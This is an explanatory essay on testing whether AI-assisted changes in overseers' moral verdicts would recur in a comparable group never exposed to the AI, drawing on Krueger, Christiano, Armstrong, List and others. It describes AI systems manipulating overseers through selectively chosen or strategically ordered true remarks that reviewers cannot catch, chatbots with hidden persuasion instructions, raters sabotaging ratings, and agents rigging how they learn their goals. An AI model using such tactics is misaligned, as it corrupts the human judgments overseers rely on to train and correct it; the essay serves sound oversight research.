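# Would people reach the same verdicts without the AI? Unexposed reflection as a test of AI-influenced changes of mind

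## The question: would people have changed their minds without the AI?

Unexposed reflection is a proposed test for changes of mind that happen while people work with an AI system. Suppose some people judge a set of cases, discuss them with an AI, and then judge them differently. In the test, a comparable group considers the same cases with the same evidence and the same amount of time, but without the AI. If this group also reaches the new judgments, careful thought would probably have changed the first group's minds anyway. If it does not, the AI may have led the first group to judgments they would not have reached on their own, though that is only one possible explanation.

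The question matters in practice because developers use human judgments to evaluate, train and correct AI systems. An *overseer* is anyone whose judgments are used this way, and a *verdict change* is a difference between an overseer's judgments of a case before and after some period of work or reflection. A verdict change may be learning, but it may also mean that the AI has distorted the standards people were using to judge it.

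### Why developers rely on human verdicts, and why overseers use AI

Nobody has defined a helpful answer or an acceptable action in a form a computer could check, so developers collect verdicts from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people rate or compare a model's outputs, and training then makes the highly rated kind more likely. The model therefore also learns from mistaken verdicts. If overseers cannot tell a sound answer from one that only looks sound, training rewards answers for looking sound. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), gives misleading information and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as examples of problems that overseers can miss.

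They also expect people to keep a role even if AI raters become better than human ones overall. AI ability is uneven, so people may still do better on certain problems, and a capable AI rater could sabotage the ratings. Finally, they argue that humans are by definition more accurate than any AI about what humans prefer, and that because human values keep developing, an AI is unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations unless someone asks them. "By definition" is a little strong, given how often people misjudge what they want. Still, the argument explains why a verdict on a moral question matters more to developers than another data point would, because they have no better authority to check it against.

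Overseers turn to AI because the work has become too hard to do well alone. Jain and colleagues asked paid raters to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models for factual accuracy. Working alone, the raters were right 75.1% of the time, and an AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time. The researchers then took the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, where people were more accurate than the AI, and gave separate groups of raters different amounts of its output. Search results and quoted evidence raised accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were up to 86% accurate on sentences the AI had judged correctly, but less accurate than unassisted raters on sentences it had got wrong. Later, with more practiced raters, the evidence no longer helped, and the fullest version of the AI's output lowered accuracy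 below the unassisted level.

The same assistant can therefore improve a judgment or make it worse, depending on how much of its own opinion it gives along with the evidence. Jain and colleagues could tell whether the assistant had helped because they had unassisted raters for comparison and, above all, an answer key, which doesn't exist for the question of whether an AI acted *acceptably*.

### How help could change the judgment it serves

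Machine-learning systems tend to fail on inputs unlike their training data, and a carefully built input can fool them even when it looks ordinary. Human judgment may have similar weak points, which writers on AI safety call *human safety problems*. People formed their moral reactions in a fairly narrow range of situations, and outside that range those reactions may be close to random.

Even an AI that sincerely tries to help a person work out what they value could find these weak points. It could come across an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive, or change the person's circumstances faster than their moral thinking can adapt. An AI could also manipulate people deliberately, and it would have an advantage over anyone defending against it. It could easily measure success by whether a person adopted the view it was promoting, while a defender has nothing so simple to optimize, because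 no one can reliably tell manipulation from useful information.

People have some defense against being misled, because they have both quick intuitions and slow explicit reasoning and usually notice a problem when the two disagree. Whether this defense is enough is disputed. Intuition and reasoning can err in the same direction, as they do in motivated reasoning, and a check that works against human persuaders might not work against an AI that can try far more arguments than any human could.

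### Krueger's two copies

David Scott Krueger, an AI researcher who later founded the nonprofit Evitable, turned this worry into a thought experiment. He had run a session at an AI safety unconference, and *Assuming we've solved X, could we do Y* (Armstrong, 2018) criticized one of its starting assumptions. The post appeared on the forum LessWrong on 11 December 2018 (GreaterWrong, 2018), and Krueger replied in the comments.

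His subject was a family of training methods that he calls super-human feedback. He explains in *My use of the phrase super human feedback* that they are meant to convey a person's intentions to an AI system better than that person could alone. In debate, for example, AIs argue with each other and a human judges. The methods assume that a *trusted decision-making process* already exists, such as a person who may think for as long as they like. The AI helpers are meant to speed that process up, so that a decision that would take it billions of years takes seconds. "But we don't aim to change the decisions," Krueger wrote.

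Krueger then imagined two copies of himself, A and B, who face the same decision and reach different conclusions. A uses some helper AIs, while B decides without them. Krueger was "more ready to trust B" because he worried that the helper AIs might have an undesirable influence on A's decision-making.

Two different people might disagree because of upbringing, expertise or temperament. The copies in this story don't differ in any of these ways, so any disagreement between them comes from the AI or from chance (a person may decide differently on a different day).

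The reason to prefer B is less clear. In the same thread, Krueger said that a person with AI advisers ought to do at least as well as the same person without them, given equal time, because the person is in charge and can ignore the advice. Preferring B therefore makes sense only if A cannot reliably tell which advice to ignore, and the fact-checking results suggest that this varies with the kind of help. Raters who saw only evidence were more reliable on average, while those who saw a wrong verdict with reasoning attached were less reliable.

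B also differs from the process Krueger wanted to speed up. He distinguished a process that *defines* what people want from a method that *approximates* it. For the definition he was willing to use, at least for discussion, something like *idealized deliberation*, meaning the reflection a person would carry out with ample time and information and without manipulation. B has no AI, but it also lacks ample time. When A and B disagree, at least one of them has departed from what idealized deliberation would conclude, but researchers can't tell which from the disagreement alone. Krueger recognized that researchers can check the AI-assisted method's decisions against those of the trusted process only on problems that the trusted process can settle quickly. On problems that would take it billions of years, they must hope that the agreement carries over. He had called the session to look for less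 naive experiments than this comparison.

Armstrong objected that the phrase "without manipulation" hides most of the difficulty. If human values are whatever people would answer after thousands of years of pondering, then the conditions under which they ponder are critical, because someone could trick or coerce them. A definition of values may solve nothing unless it says what counts as trickery, and working that out is much of the problem. The comparison between A and B has some appeal because it keeps one suspected source of trickery away from B without requiring anyone to define trickery first.

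### Why the changed person cannot settle the matter

An easier test would be to ask A, who remembers the old view, holds the new one, and can say whether the AI's arguments were good.

Successful brainwashing can also leave its victim in favor of the process. Someone who comes home from a retreat convinced that its leader has the truth will probably describe the retreat as the moment they began to see clearly. By their new standards, the retreat was good because it led them to the correct view. Almost any process that changes a person's values can win approval in this way, so the approval is weak evidence that the change was good. But it doesn't count against the change, because a person who has really learned something will also approve. The person's earlier self is not a neutral judge either, since it had not yet heard the arguments.

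Experiments suggest that people may not notice when a chatbot is pushing them to change their moral judgments. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated the immorality of short scenarios on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Each participant then discussed some scenarios with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to shift the rating, and others with a neutral chatbot that kept to non-moral conversation. The persuading chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above five, and for strictness if it was below five. Among people pushed toward strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Among those pushed toward leniency, it fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings in the neutral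 condition did not change significantly. Participants found the two chatbots about equally convincing.

The study is small, and the chatbot always pushed toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people are asked again. That drift might explain the changes, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out. Their evidence that people were unaware of the influence is indirect, since it comes from ratings of how likable and convincing the chatbots were. But the direction of the push depended only on which side of five a person's first rating fell, not on the merits of the case, and participants' own impressions gave them little warning of that.

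*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) also found a lasting effect. People talked with a language model built around a particular moral theory. Two weeks after talking with a deontological model, which judges acts by duties and rules, participants still leaned further toward deontological judgments than they had at the start. So a cooling-off period would not necessarily expose undue influence.

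Armstrong doubts that someone else could read the conversation and decide whether the AI had explained or manipulated. In *How much can value learning be disentangled*, his longer answer to Krueger, he notes that an honest expert explaining something to a less informed person will simplify, leave things out, and stress whatever helps, just as a clever manipulator would. Banning falsehoods doesn't help much, because a manipulator can use only true statements. Armstrong thinks that extreme manipulation differs from explanation and that banning certain practices might be worthwhile, but he sees no clear boundary between explanation and manipulation.

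A commenter under that post showed how true information can do harm. Suppose a person must choose between two options and expects the first to yield 1 on average and the second 2. Both estimates are too high, but the person is right to prefer the second option, because the real averages are 1/2 and 2/3. An adviser then shows the person a long run of genuine results from the second option only. The person's estimate for that option falls to about 2/3, while the estimate for the first stays at 1, so the person switches to the first and ends up worse off. The person's beliefs became more accurate overall, and checking the adviser's statements would turn up no errors.

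More basically, a reviewer cannot judge the AI's arguments in the transcript without reading them, and reading them exposes the reviewer to the same influence.

### From two copies to two groups

The test therefore needs people who have had no contact with the AI. Since nobody can copy an overseer, the practical version compares two groups. The *exposed group* reflects with an AI's help or after hearing its arguments. The *unexposed group* is made up of comparable people who reflect on the same cases without any contact with the AI, its arguments or the exposed group. *Reproduction* occurs when the unexposed group reaches the exposed group's change of verdict on its own. Researchers already study how organized discussion changes opinion without AI, notably in deliberative polls, which survey a random sample of citizens before and after balanced briefing and debate.

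In an invented example, an AI system in a hospital withholds a prognosis from a patient because the patient's family has asked it to. Forty overseers read the record, and 12 of them (30%) judge that the AI acted acceptably. After they discuss the case with an AI assistant, 28 of them (70%) do. The assistant may have raised a *consideration* they had missed, meaning a fact, argument, distinction or example that bears on the verdict, such as the fact that some patients want their relatives to hear such news first. Or it may have worn them down. Another 40 comparable overseers, 30% of whom also approve at first, get the same record and the same amount of time, but no AI.

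If the unexposed group ends at 68%, the assistant appears to have done what Krueger hoped for and changed nothing except, possibly, how quickly people changed their minds. If the group ends at 55%, reflection alone seems to account for 25 of the 40 percentage points and the assistant for the other 15, whether through good argument or mere pressure. If it ends at 32%, reflection has moved almost no one, and nearly the whole change appears to depend on the AI. This last result would alarm anyone who trusts copy B.

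People disagree about how far these first impressions hold up. One view is that agreement with unexposed people is a sign of real learning, so the 68% is reassuring and the 32% is worrying. Another is that reflection has no single endpoint, because people's conclusions can depend on the order in which they meet the considerations, even if they eventually meet them all. A third is that an AI can find a good reason that no unexposed person would have found, so the 32% might only reflect reasons that forty people missed.

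## The view that agreement with unexposed people marks real learning

In the hospital example, the rise in approval from 30% to 70% combines the AI assistant's effect with the effect extra time and thought would have had anyway. People who treat agreement with an unexposed group as a sign of real learning start from this observation.

### What the AI adds to a change of mind

Researchers sometimes measure an AI's influence by how much people change their minds. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, uses "belief shift" to evaluate an interface that discloses an AI's manipulative tactics to the user. The researchers had built the AI to manipulate, so they already knew what was pushing people. Developers who watch overseers work with an ordinary assistant don't know what is causing a shift, and even a shift of 40 percentage points could be entirely due to learning.

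A control group shows how people answer when nobody is steering them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested ways to get people to express preferences as a training algorithm assumes they do. Participants were randomly assigned to one of three conditions. Two pushed people toward different assumed patterns, and the third did not push them, so the researchers could measure the effect of each push against it.

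The same subtraction works for verdict changes:

*effect of the AI = (exposed group after − exposed group before) − (unexposed group after − unexposed group before)*

With the exposed group's 40-point rise in the first bracket, the three possible results in the hospital example come out as follows.

| Unexposed approval at the end | Unexposed change | Effect of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 38 points | 2 points |
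| 55% | 25 points | 15 points |
| 32% | 2 points | 38 points |

The formula is valid only if the exposed group, left alone, would have moved as far as the unexposed group did. Random assignment makes this reasonable to assume. If overseers decide for themselves whether to use the assistant, those who choose it may already have been unsure and about to change their minds, in which case the formula's estimate of the AI's effect will include changes the AI did not cause. Chance differences between two groups of forty people also make a 2-point effect impossible to tell from zero.

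### Christiano's model of a distorted judgment

The subtraction measures how far the AI moved people, but it doesn't show why anyone should trust them less for having moved. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, gave an argument for trusting them less in an online exchange with Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong. Dai had asked Christiano to imagine an attacker whose AI talks to him, perhaps for years, to convert him to some ideology. Dai wanted to know how an automated filter could distinguish this from an ordinary conversation about morality.

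In Christiano's simplest case, an AI is supposed to act on X, the judgment a person would reach after idealized deliberation. Nobody can carry out that deliberation, so the AI has to observe X′, the judgment the person reaches after a realistic amount of thought. From X′ it forms X″, its best guess at X. An attacker sends the person a message designed to distort X′, hoping to change X″ as well.

Suppose, for illustration, that X is equally likely to be "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and that an undisturbed person gets it right 80% of the time. If this person says "acceptable", the AI can be 80% confident that X is "acceptable". Now suppose the attacker's message turns half of all "unacceptable" verdicts into "acceptable" ones, whatever the truth. The person then says "acceptable" 90% of the time when X is "acceptable" and 60% of the time when X is "unacceptable". Hearing "acceptable" now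 justifies only 60% confidence (90 out of 150), and the share of correct verdicts has fallen from 80% to 65%.

If the AI accounts for the message, the attacker gains nothing on average. The AI receives the verdict "acceptable" 75% of the time and then assigns a 60% probability to X being "acceptable". The other 25% of the time, it receives "unacceptable" and lowers that probability to 20%. The weighted average is 50%, the same as the starting probability. The attack works only against someone who takes the verdicts at face value, such as a developer who trains on every rating without asking what the raters had been reading.

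Christiano concluded that if a message moves X′ in a direction the attacker can predict, X′ becomes less informative about X. This is true of the message above, which works equally well whether or not its conclusion is true, but it is too strong a claim about good teaching. Suppose a message corrected half of the mistaken "unacceptable" verdicts and left the correct ones alone. It would also push people predictably toward "acceptable", but an "acceptable" verdict would now justify about 82% confidence, and an "unacceptable" one about 89%. We can't tell from how far people moved whether a message persuades them only when it should, which is what matters.

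Christiano acknowledged that other people's behavior is also evidence about X, and that an attacker may know things about those people that the defender doesn't. He also thought it more accurate to see idealized deliberation as something people do together than as something they do alone. Both points suggest looking at what other people conclude when they haven't received the message.

### The remarks nobody sees

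Dai had in mind an attack in which no single message looks suspicious. In Christiano's more detailed account, the attacker generates several things a person might plausibly say and sends only the one it predicts would push the listener furthest toward the desired conclusion. Every remark is natural, and a random selection would do no harm, but errors accumulate if the attacker always picks the most favorable remark.

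In the hospital case, suppose half of the sensible remarks people might make favor the AI system's decision and half count against it. An attacker who draws four remarks at a time can send a favorable one unless all four are unfavorable, which happens once in sixteen draws. About nine in ten remarks that reach an overseer will therefore favor the system. The overseer hears sensible points that mostly agree, and cannot tell whether someone selected them or the case for the system really is that good.

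According to Christiano, even a defending AI as capable as the attacker would have this difficulty. It could tell which of two remarks is more persuasive, but it would not see the remarks the attacker had passed over. He expected the defender to catch on after a few rounds, when the errors kept leaning the same way. That helps if the defender can recognize an error, which is the hard part of a moral question. (Dai had considered a filter that flags opinions a person would not naturally hold, but worried that it would discourage honest changes of mind.)

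An unexposed group can supply the remarks that the AI left out. If the sensible points divide evenly, people discussing the hospital record among themselves should raise about as many on one side as on the other, and their verdicts should not shift heavily toward approval. If the points run nine to one in the system's favor, the group's discussion should show that too. When the group reaches the same verdicts as people who heard the AI, that is a sign that the AI's remarks were a fair sample of what there was to say. This test works only for remarks that people would make on their own, and an AI may also raise considerations that they could not have thought of themselves.

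The unexposed overseers do not have to be as clever as the AI. Christiano thought that recognizing a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as composing one. If so, people who review an AI's arguments may miss manipulation by a more sophisticated AI. But the unexposed overseers don't see those arguments, so they have no manipulation to recognize and only have to think about the hospital.

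### Baselines without the AI in formal work

Several researchers have built a similar comparison into mathematical accounts of what an AI should aim for. Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) takes its central term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Indirect normativity means giving an AI the goal of doing whatever some process of reflection would recommend, without stating the recommendation in advance. *Indirect decision theory* defines the value of a possible world as how good a person would judge it "after an idealized process of reflection".

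Christiano's 2012 version uses a model of one human brain, which reflects for a very long time in a favorable environment and then produces the goal. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares this with defining a number as the count of primes below 2 to the power 2^100, which is precise even though nobody can compute the exact answer. Christiano did not think his proposal adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. He later moved toward definitions based on people living in the real world, partly because imagined people in very unfamiliar circumstances might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones. An unexposed group goes further in this direction because its members actually exist, but they have only hours to think, rather than the centuries given to the imagined brain.

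Stuart Armstrong, who had doubted that "without manipulation" could define anything, also studied this problem from the AI's side. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), he, Leike and colleagues considered an AI that learns its goal from people while already acting on what it has learned. Such an AI may be able to influence what it learns so that it ends up with a goal that is easy to achieve. Their example is a child who settles on a career by asking one parent. Succeeding as a banker is easy and earns 10 points, while succeeding as a doctor earns 1.

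If a child asks one parent which career to pursue, and both parents are certain to give the same answer, the child can only discover what they think. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning *uninfluenceable*, because the goal depends on facts about the world and the learner cannot change it. If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask, and the learning is *riggable*. In an intermediate case, each parent is independently as likely to say "banker" as "doctor", so the chance of hearing "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. The process is *unriggable* because the child cannot shift the average, but whenever the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent still decides the career.

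The researchers also simulated this story with an agent moving around a small grid. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided asking either one and went straight for the banker's money. Its goal stayed half banker and half doctor until it asked, and it could score higher on that mixed goal than on the doctor goal alone.

Their remedy uses a counterfactual. An agent whose goal is to maximize whatever reward function someone writes in an envelope an hour from now can write that function itself. If the goal instead refers to what someone would have written "if we had not turned you on", the agent gains nothing by tampering with the envelope, because the altered contents are no evidence of what the person would have written without the agent. An unexposed group is an attempt to find out what people would have concluded without the AI.

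The simulations also show a limit. Armstrong and colleagues had to choose a default course of action for the counterfactual agent, and they chose to have it ask the mother, which made her answer correct by definition. The agent could not influence her answer, but the mathematics does not guarantee that she is a good judge of careers.

Recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos a person sees, raise the same question about tastes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared how users' preferences change under a given recommender with how they would change under one that picks items at random. They called the changes under the random recommender *natural preference shifts*, and treated that recommender as a rough stand-in for having none.

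All the users in this work were simulated. The researchers trained one recommender to maximize long-term engagement, and it drove users' preferences into one narrow region. They then scored the items users chose by how much the same users would have valued them if their preferences had developed naturally. The engagement-maximizing recommender scored −1.09. A second recommender, which they penalized for departing from users' initial and natural preferences, scored 4.57, but its engagement score was 5.28, compared with 7.49 for the first. The researchers acknowledged that this approach is overcautious. Some shifts that are not natural are also harmless, so it will penalize some recommenders that do no damage.

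Two later papers develop the idea and make its weaknesses clearer. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue that any claim that an AI influenced someone needs a baseline, and they use inaction as theirs. By their definition, an AI influences a person if the person's preferences are likely to develop differently than they would if the AI did nothing. In one of their examples, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, which he does not want beforehand but would want more of afterward. They point out that a different story with exactly the same mathematical structure can make the influence look desirable. The comparison with inaction therefore cannot show whether a change in preferences is an improvement.

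They also compared eight possible goals for an AI whose users change. Judging the AI by the preferences users would have developed without it gives up on helping them develop better ones. Forbidding any departure from natural development was worse, because in most of the examples it required the AI to do nothing. This is a problem for anyone who wants to treat every departure from the unexposed group as damage.

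In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) let a person's preferences under the AI depart from a baseline, but they cap both the total distance and the gap at any one step. They leave the choice of baseline open. In some settings it might be minimal intervention, but for an educational AI the natural comparison may be a human tutor. They warn that a baseline without intervention is insufficient when people's existing preferences are tied to harm, as in addiction or discrimination. If unexposed overseers share a prejudice, an assistant that talks the exposed group out of it will look like a bad influence.

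### How much a match is worth

Even with a suitable baseline, reproduction is evidence of learning, not proof. Suppose a developer initially thinks it equally likely that the exposed group learned something and that the AI merely influenced it. Suppose also, for illustration, that an unexposed group would reproduce a verdict change with probability 0.8 if the change came from learning and 0.2 if it came from mere influence. Reproduction is then four times as likely under learning, so observing it raises the probability of learning from 50% to 80%. If the unexposed group does not reproduce the change, the probability falls to 20%.

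The result depends considerably on the developer's initial confidence. A developer who was 90% confident that people had learned something should still be 69% confident after a failure to reproduce the change. One who began at 20% should rise to 50% after a success. The result also depends on the gap between 0.8 and 0.2, which nobody has measured. If AIs often teach people things they would not have worked out alone, the 0.8 should be lower, and a failure is weaker evidence against learning.

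This calculation omits a third possibility, that people tend to drift toward the same mistake with or without an AI. Suppose learning and mere influence each have a 40% chance and shared error has 20%, and that unexposed people reproduce shared errors as often as they reproduce learning. A match then lowers the probability of mere influence to 14%, and raises learning to 57% and shared error to 29%. Learning remains twice as likely as shared error. A match is therefore good evidence that the AI was not responsible for the change, but it doesn't show that the new verdict is right.

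### Agreement without learning

Both groups can make the same mistake because they rely on the same evidence. If the hospital record leaves out the patient's request to hear any bad news first, both groups may wrongly come to approve of the AI system's silence, however long they spend reading the record.

In *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, Patrick Hassan argues that people can also agree for reasons unconnected with the merits of a case. Philosophers such as Michael Smith and Michael Huemer take growing agreement on matters like slavery as a sign that there are objective moral facts. Hassan replies that an eloquent speaker can win people over with a bad argument, and that people may go along with a majority because they are afraid to stand out. In a 1936 experiment, people watched a spot of light that appeared to move in a dark room. Their accounts of its movement differed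 greatly at first, but converged once they had to describe it to a group. Sometimes people value agreement for its own sake, as when a football team needs matching shirts but either red or blue would do.

Overseers kept away from an AI can still be swayed by one another's eloquence. Forty people who have talked one another into a view provide much less evidence than forty who reached it separately. Organizers can reduce this problem by collecting verdicts in private and by using several small groups that never meet. They can do less about culture, since overseers from the same country and profession may share assumptions that none of them thinks to mention.

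Huemer thinks unrelated accidents could push moral opinion in the same direction in so many places only by a large coincidence. A version of this argument supports using unexposed groups from different backgrounds, because pressure within one group cannot explain why ten groups in ten countries reached the same verdict. Hassan's reply to the historical argument also applies here. He argues that shared features of human psychology can produce the same pattern everywhere, for example if people tend to keep the norms that suit their emotions. He wants evidence that people changed their views *because* of good arguments, which a count of how many ended up agreeing does not provide.

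The possibility that careful people share the same mistakes is a serious objection to treating their agreement as proof of moral truth. It is a weaker objection to using the test to check whether the AI has introduced new mistakes. A developer who relies on human verdicts has already accepted the mistakes careful people share, and will want to know about any the AI has added. Whether unexposed people reach the same verdict is directly relevant to that question.

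But matching percentages are a weaker form of reproduction than they appear. The exposed group's rise from 12 approving overseers to 28 could mean that 16 people switched to approval and nobody else changed their verdict. It could also mean that all 40 reversed their verdicts, with the 28 who had disapproved now approving and the 12 who had approved now disapproving. An unexposed group in which 15 people switched to approval would end at 68% and seem to confirm either explanation.

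Armstrong and colleagues describe a similar reversal. A coin toss decides whether an agent will play White or Black at chess, and normally the agent earns its reward when its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to earn the reward when its opponent wins instead. Either way, there is a 50% chance that the reward will depend on a White victory, so the average shows no interference. But the agent can now earn its reward by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning. Developers can catch such reversals among overseers by recording each person's first and last verdict as well as the group's totals.

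The groups may also agree for different reasons. Suppose the exposed overseers approve because the assistant pointed out that some patients want their relatives to hear bad news first, while the unexposed overseers approve because they think a hospital should respect a family's request. The next record concerns a patient who has said in writing that she wants to be told before anyone else. Most of the exposed group would object to the system's silence, and much of the unexposed group would not. A developer who compared only the percentages on the first case would conclude that the groups agree, even though their verdicts on the second would train an AI to treat this patient in opposite ways.

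## The view that reflection has no single endpoint to reproduce

An unexposed group is a useful check on an AI only if a second unexposed group would have reached about the same verdict. Suppose the forty overseers who reread the hospital record without an assistant end at 32% approval, but another forty, equally careful and also unexposed, would have ended at 68%. The gap between 32% and the exposed group's 70% is then weak evidence of the assistant's influence, because two groups that didn't use it would differ by almost as much.

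One reason to expect such gaps is *path dependence*, which means that the order in which people encounter considerations can affect their conclusions. An overseer who starts with the patient's right to know may come to see the family's request as an intrusion. Another who starts with the family's role in caring for the patient may see the right to know as one interest among several. When each later hears the other point, they hear it as an objection to a view they already hold.

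This is a problem for idealized deliberation as well as for the test. Some philosophers define what is valuable for a person as whatever that person would value after such deliberation, which explains how the person's present opinions can be mistaken. But if someone would end up with one set of values after reading a shelf of books from left to right, and another after reading it from right to left, the definition gives two answers. More information won't decide between them, since the person has read every book in both cases. Asking which order the person would prefer may not help either, because that preference could depend on what they have read so far.

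Christiano's model of a distorted judgment assumed that idealized deliberation would reach a single verdict, X, and that an undisturbed person's verdict was evidence of X. If idealized deliberation could reach several verdicts, it is no longer clear what an undisturbed person is right or wrong about.

### The suit and the drowning child

In *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (2004), the philosopher Christian List formally models how the order in which someone considers logically connected claims can affect their verdicts. The person has an initial inclination about each claim, the verdict they would give if they considered it alone. They follow that inclination unless the claims they have already accepted imply a verdict, in which case they accept the implied verdict. List calls this the priority-to-the-past rule and suggests that courts follow something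 like it when they decide by precedent.

A familiar puzzle in moral philosophy shows what the rule can do. Many people find each of these claims plausible:

- It is wrong to let a child drown in order to save an expensive suit.
- It is permissible to buy the suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child.
- There is no morally relevant difference between the two cases.

The claims cannot all be true. If the cases don't differ morally, keeping the suit dry and buying the suit are either both permissible or both wrong.

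Suppose a woman considers the drowning child first and then accepts that the cases do not differ morally. When she then considers whether she may buy the suit, her earlier commitments rule it out, and she concludes that she must donate. Now suppose she considers the drowning child, then the purchase, and only then whether the cases differ. She has already accepted that she may buy the suit, so she concludes that there must be a moral difference, even if she can't say what it is. She had the same information and inclinations both times and made no logical mistake, but she reached opposite conclusions about whether she may buy the suit.

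She can consider the three claims in six orders, and she always gives up whichever comes last. In two of these orders, the last claim is the one about the drowning child, so she ends up believing that it is permissible to let the child drown. Hardly anyone would accept this, and most people would go back and reconsider one of the other claims. Someone who knew which claim she trusted least could give that one up whatever the order. The puzzle therefore produces path dependence only in people who are reluctant to reopen questions they have settled. List's model assumes this reluctance, and experiments on order effects in moral judgment can test how strong it is in real people.

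List proved that, under the priority-to-the-past rule, two orders can lead to contradictory verdicts on a claim if and only if the person's initial inclinations are inconsistent with respect to it. Someone whose inclinations are all consistent will not reach contradictory verdicts under different orders, although they may still settle a question under one order that they leave open under another. This helps developers only a little, because they need moral verdicts most in cases where people's intuitions conflict.

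A group can be path-dependent even if every member is consistent. In an example List adapts from the philosopher Philip Pettit, three government ministers all oppose a tax increase. They also agree that they cannot spend more on education, health and defense together without raising taxes. Each spending increase has the support of two ministers. If they vote on taxes first, they rule out an increase, approve more money for education and health, and then have to refuse more for defense. If they vote on spending first, they approve all three items and commit themselves to a tax increase that every one of them opposes. A panel of overseers that settled a case point by point could have the same problem. List showed that every rule for combining opinions claim by claim, not just majority voting, sometimes has this problem if it weighs members equally, allows them any consistent set of opinions,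 and has to decide every claim.

Whoever sets the order in which people consider claims can choose the result without changing anyone's inclination about any single claim. Path dependence therefore doesn't by itself excuse an AI whose users end up somewhere unusual, even though they may only have taken another route. Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, use the same model to explain why a person's choices can change with how someone describes a problem. In the hospital case, an assistant that always began with the family's wishes could push verdicts toward approval using only true and relevant remarks. Christiano's attacker had to leave some remarks out, but this assistant could include them all, so a reviewer who checked the transcript for omissions would find none.

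### Experiences that change the judge

A related difficulty arises for full-information accounts of well-being, according to which what is good for a person is what they would want if they knew everything relevant. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this approach is "unworkable". As the LessWrong post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* summarizes his reasons, Sobel thinks that people can judge some kinds of life only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. An imaginary adviser who tried out a person's possible lives one after another might therefore rank them differently depending on which came first.

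Sobel considers erasing the adviser's memory after each life, so that the adviser meets each one fresh, and restoring all the memories at the end. But someone who suddenly remembers hundreds of lives has a very different outlook from anyone who lived just one of them, and may be a poor judge of what each was like. Sobel also worries that the process would drive the adviser insane. A further problem, "too many voices", arises because people's outlooks change as they age. An idealized version of you at twenty and one at fifty may give conflicting advice, and it seems arbitrary to listen to only one of them.

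Connie Rosati made a similar argument in 1995, which Norlin (1995) summarizes in *Review of "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good"*. Rosati contrasts choosing a life with choosing an ice cream. Eating licorice ice cream leaves you with the same tastes as eating peach. But a life of sympathetic attention to others develops sensibilities that a life of determined obtuseness would stifle, and you must already be a certain sort of person to fully appreciate either life. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they would have no stable personality on which to base a preference. Rosati also argues that what is good for you must connect with what you care about, and that you may not care what such an adviser wants.

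Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that the adviser is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible. He also points out that her arguments apply to knowing everything about one's options, not to knowing as much as one can. Rosati also worries that full-information accounts tie people to their current motives and so give no guidance on what kind of person to become. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu responds by suggesting that a person's ideals be counted among those motives. Sobel's argument loses its force if the ideal judge is allowed to make mistakes, according to *Against utilitarianism*, a survey of the replies to him.

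These replies work better for an experiment than for a definition of the good. A study of overseers only needs to find out what people conclude from a limited record, and they can judge what the AI system did without living the patient's life. But some considerations change the person who takes them in. An overseer who has spent an afternoon listening to bereaved families may be unable to read the record as they did that morning. Researchers therefore cannot reliably test two orders of presentation on the same person and have to give each order to a different group.

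### How far reflection spreads people out

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, compares moral reflection to a random, or at least partly random, walk through the possible views. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk 10 meters will still be close together, whichever way they go, but that tells us little about how far apart they will be after 100 miles. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that people have done very little moral reflection so far, and that their present agreement is therefore weak evidence that further reflection would bring them together.

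Whether people's views spread out depends on whether anything pulls them back. Suppose a person's view is a position on a line, and each round of reflection moves it by a random step with a standard deviation of 1. If the steps are independent, their variances add, so after 100 steps the variance is 100 and the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's views have spread, is 10.

Now suppose that before each step the person moves 10% of the way back toward a center that everyone shares. This multiplies the existing variance by 0.81, and the new step adds 1. The variance levels off at 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, for a standard deviation of about 2.3.

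| Steps of reflection | Spread with no pull | Spread with a pull |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2.3 |

Nobody knows which column is closer to real moral reflection, or how many steps people take in a week. Whether people converge is an empirical question, but a short study will have trouble answering it, because the two processes in the table look almost the same after four steps even though one will eventually spread people apart without limit.

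The essay is about reflection as extensive as that in the last row of the table, or far more so. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine future people using AI to simulate billions of personal reflection processes, each lasting millions of years, and perhaps also altering their own natures. Their scenario gives almost no reason to expect two groups of overseers to diverge during a study lasting weeks. Likewise, agreement after a few weeks would be weak evidence that much longer reflection converges on a single endpoint.

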